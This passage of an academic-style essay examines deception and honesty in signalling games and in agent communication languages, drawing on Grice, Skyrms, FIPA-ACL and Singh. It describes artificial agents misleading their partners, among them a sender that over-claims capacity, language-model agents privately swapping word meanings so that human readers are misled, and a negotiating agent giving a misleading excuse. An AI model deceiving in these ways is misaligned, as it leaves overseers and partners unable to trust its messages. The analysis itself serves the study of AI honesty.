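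The same problem would affect an audit of artificial agents. If the parcel is in the front bedroom, the signal "upstairs" is true and helpful, but it also raises the probability of the back bedroom from 1/4 to 1/2, so it carries misinformation by Skyrms's definition.

A vague but truthful report can even count as deception when interests differ. In the shared-computer example, the sender wants 0.05 more capacity than its job needs. Suppose the job needs 0.25 and the sender truthfully reports a need between 0.13 and 0.47. The receiver reserves 0.30, which is what the sender wants and 0.05 more than the receiver would have reserved had it known the need. The sender's vagueness has benefited the sender and left the receiver worse off, even though the report still brought the receiver closer to the truth.

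Fallis and Lewis would count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online essay on the same puzzle, measures accuracy by the logarithm of the probability the receiver gives to the true state. By that measure, "upstairs" makes the receiver's probabilities more accurate.

An awkward consequence of the repair is that the fireflies' mating signal stops being deceptive once the imitation has become established. By then, the signal rules out the possibility that neither kind of female is nearby, just as lifting the cup rules out one place for the ball, but it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two kinds. Fallis and Lewis accept this consequence, although the signal was deceptive when the imitation began and males took it as strong evidence of a mate.

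They also object to how Skyrms measures the sender's benefit. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, whereas it would have earned 0 if the receiver had known the truth. But the sender would have earned 12 with another signal, which reveals nothing and misleads nobody. Sending the misleading signal may therefore be a mistake, even though it benefits the sender by Skyrms's measure.

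With artificial agents, a researcher can often settle such a case by examining how the agents were trained. If rewards made the misleading signal more frequent, the sender's use of it is not accidental. If the signal earned less reward than the alternatives and was becoming rarer, the sender may not have finished learning.

### When "north" means south

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in a north room or a south room. A sender always signals "north" when the parcel is in the south room and "south" when it is in the north room. At first the receiver takes the signals literally and searches the wrong room every time. After some failures it learns to search the room the signal doesn't name, and from then on it always finds the parcel. Players in the signalling game likewise succeed when both swap the signals.

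The sender did not change its behaviour, but its signals stopped misleading anyone. The maxim of Quality cannot be applied within this pair until a convention fixes what the signals mean. An observer could say that the sender always lies, or that "north" means south, and nothing in the pair's messages, acts or payoffs favours the first description.

A sender that only sometimes swaps the words is different. The next table assumes that the receiver has learned exactly how often the sender names the wrong room, again going by the words' ordinary meanings, and that the receiver gives each room a probability of 0.5 before any signal.

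| How often the sender names the wrong room | Receiver's probability for the true room after a wrong name | After a right name |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 1 |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Always | 1 | – |

When 20% of the names are wrong, a wrong name moves even this well-informed receiver away from the truth. Wrong names help the receiver when 80% are wrong, and the right ones mislead it. So a learned code can contain misleading signals, but only as exceptions to a more common use.

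That common use can include deception, as with the fireflies. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, therefore separate a signal's content from the information it carries. If the two were the same, the firefly's signal would mean "receptive *Photinus* female or hungry predator", and it could never be false. They propose finding the content in situations where sender and receiver have the same interests. *Photinus* males and females both gain when the signal brings them together, so it means "I am a receptive *Photinus* female", and it is false when the predator sends it.

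Subordinate capuchin monkeys sometimes give an alarm call for a predator on the ground when there is none, to take food from a dominant monkey. In one set of observations, these calls made nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40% of the time. On this account, the call still means danger because it gets that meaning from occasions when caller and hearers both benefit from escape.

A designer could use the same method on a learned code. The designer would record how agents use each symbol in tasks with a shared reward, treat that use as the symbol's meaning, and then look for departures from it in tasks where the agents compete. The designer could then test whether the agents follow the maxim of Quality, provided that they use the same symbols in both kinds of task.

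Researchers sometimes disagree about how to infer a signal's meaning from behaviour. Skyrms and Barrett describe a code in which a sender uses signal 1 for both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably for state 3. They conclude that signal 2 means state 3, since the sender never uses it for anything else. Jonathan Birch proposes taking meanings from the nearest code that distinguishes all the states. In that code, signal 2 may stand for state 2, even though the actual sender never uses it in that state. A designer who follows Birch might then count every use of signal 2 as false.

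Quality also becomes meaningful again when a new partner arrives. A receiver that learned the ordinary use of "north" with someone else will go to the wrong room when it meets the sender that swaps the words. The same kind of mismatch arose in Chauhan and Bera's drone task when agents met partners from another training run. Neither partner was lying, because they had never shared a convention. But if both had joined a system with a published code, the one that departed from it would be at fault.

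Natural language supplies such a code in advance. Two language-model agents could privately swap "north" and "south" and still work well together, but the words would keep their English meanings, so an engineer reading the messages would look for the parcel in the wrong room. Grice held that people should assume a speaker intends what the words normally convey unless they have good reason to think otherwise. By that standard, the agents should explain their private code to the engineer, even though they don't need the explanation themselves.

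### Do language models mean what they write?

A language model's message can be false whether or not the model means anything by it. If a model writes "The warehouse has room for sand" when the warehouse is full, the sentence is false because of what the words mean in English and what is in the warehouse. Whether the model has asserted anything is a separate question, and there are at least three defensible positions on it.

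One view is that a model's words have meaning but the model means nothing by them, so a false message is a fault rather than a lie. Grice was inclined to say that a red traffic light meant that traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that anyone, such as the local authority, meant this by a particular change of the light. He still thought that the light's meaning involved some reference to somebody's intentions. Similarly, a model's sentence could get its meaning from the people who use English.

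A second position is that a model can mean what it writes if its choice of words depends in the right way on a goal. Grice's own remarks support this view more than his definition suggests. He denied that his account filled conversation with complicated psychological events, and thought people judge intentions in speech much as they do in other behaviour. An explicit plan is strong evidence of intention but isn't conclusive, since a man may plan to throw a letter away and then absent-mindedly post it. Without an explicit plan, people go by normal usage and the speaker's evident purpose, so they assume that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump.

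Researchers can apply these tests to language models. In the block-building game, the Directors wrote private reasoning as well as public messages. A plan in that reasoning to tell the Builder about a missing block would be evidence of intention, though not conclusive, because the plan may not have produced the message. The negotiating agents' misleading excuse about a fixed appointment in *Trilemma* is another kind of evidence. It is hard to explain as random error because it appeared where it served a goal.

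Grice's third condition is harder to test because it concerns how the message produces its effect on the audience. An experimenter could give a receiving model the same sentence twice, labelled once as a teammate's report and once as randomly generated text. If the receiver acts on the sentence only when it is labelled as a teammate's report, it is treating the message like the drawing rather than the photograph. The experimenter would then have to test whether the sender takes that difference in the receiver's response into account when choosing its words.

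The third position ties assertion to responsibility. Someone who asserts something can be called on to defend it, and loses standing if it proves false. *Honesty and Its Limits* takes a related view when it reserves honesty for systems that people can treat as persons. An agent that exists for one task and keeps no record of its claims has little standing to lose, so on this account its operator may have to answer for them. A practical advantage of this position is that an outsider can establish who is responsible for a message without first settling whether the sender has a mind.

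### Sincerity conditions that nobody can check

Designers of older agent languages tried to write belief and intention into the rules for messages. In KQML, which came out of a US defence research programme in the late 1980s, an agent can send a "tell" message with the content "raining" to report something in its knowledge base. Each agent is supposed to have one, at least in effect, however its programmer built it.

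FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, set stricter conditions in its standard for a later language, FIPA-ACL. An agent may send an "inform" message only if it meets three:

1. It believes that the content is true.
2. It intends the receiver to believe the content too.
3. It does not already believe that the receiver has a view on whether the content is true.

The standard states the first and third conditions as a formula, in which i is the sender, j the receiver and φ the content:

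Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Bᵢφ means that the sender believes φ. The part after ∧ ("and") means that the sender does not believe that the receiver already has a firm or uncertain opinion about φ. The first condition corresponds to Quality and the third to part of Quantity, much like Monz's rules for his agents. FIPA justifies the third by rationality rather than courtesy, since an agent can't sensibly try to bring about something it thinks is already the case. The sender doesn't have to find out what the receiver knows.

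The standard also comes close to Grice's account of meaning. A receiver that gets an "inform" message is entitled to conclude that the sender believes the content and wants the receiver to believe it. Recognising this intention gives the receiver a reason to believe the content, as Grice required, but whether it does so depends on how far it trusts the sender.

These conditions also affect an agent that passes on someone else's claim. Under what FIPA calls strong proxying, the go-between must believe the claim before it can inform a third agent of it. Under weak proxying, it reports only that the original sender intends to inform the third agent. This keeps a relayed claim separate from a second opinion. The searchers in Farr and colleagues' simulation lost that distinction when their own guesses came back to them and they counted them as new evidence.

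In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that such rules are useless as a standard if nobody can tell whether an agent has obeyed them. He asked how an outsider could establish, for example, that an agent believes it is raining. Most agents have no part of their program labelled "beliefs" where one could look for the word "raining", and two agents with identical entries there might behave so differently that it would be hard to say they had the same beliefs. Without an entry to inspect, anyone can claim anything about what the agent believes. Compliance would then depend on the programmer's documentation, even though describing a program as correct does not make it correct.

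Singh also thought the conditions forbid useful messages. At the end of a negotiation, an agent might say, "Okay, so the price is $5," to confirm the deal. This breaks the third condition, because the agent believes its partner already accepts the price. And a language that assumes sincerity is unsuitable for commerce, where agents may have reasons to mislead.

He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. When agents join a group, they take on roles, and each role carries obligations that other members can check. For a seller and a buyer, these might include:

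- The seller must answer requests for a price.
- The seller must quote the same price to every agent within a set period.
- The seller must honour a quote if the buyer replies in time.
- The buyer's payment must go through.

Suppose a seller quotes $5 to one buyer and $6 to another within the same hour. Anyone who sees both messages can identify the breach without inspecting the seller's code. Companies can therefore keep their code secret while others test whether their agents comply. Similarly, a person who makes the winning bid at an auction owes the money even if she never intended to pay.

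Commitments do not replace everything that Quality covers. A seller could quote every buyer $5, honour every quote and still say falsely that the goods are new. The group could make the seller liable for that claim, but enforcing the liability would require evidence about the goods. If only one agent has seen inside a warehouse, it can misreport what it saw consistently, and a record of its messages won't reveal the error. The group also needs rules about when agents may cancel or change commitments.

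The problem remains with newer agents. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis, Singh and colleagues, 2013) describes software engineering as increasingly about open systems whose autonomous participants are built in different ways. Language models fit that description, and they have no labelled store of beliefs either. But software can check a model's claims against the evidence the model received, as it did in *MASBench*. This makes the second Quality maxim, which requires adequate evidence, easier to enforce than the first, which depends on what the speaker believes.
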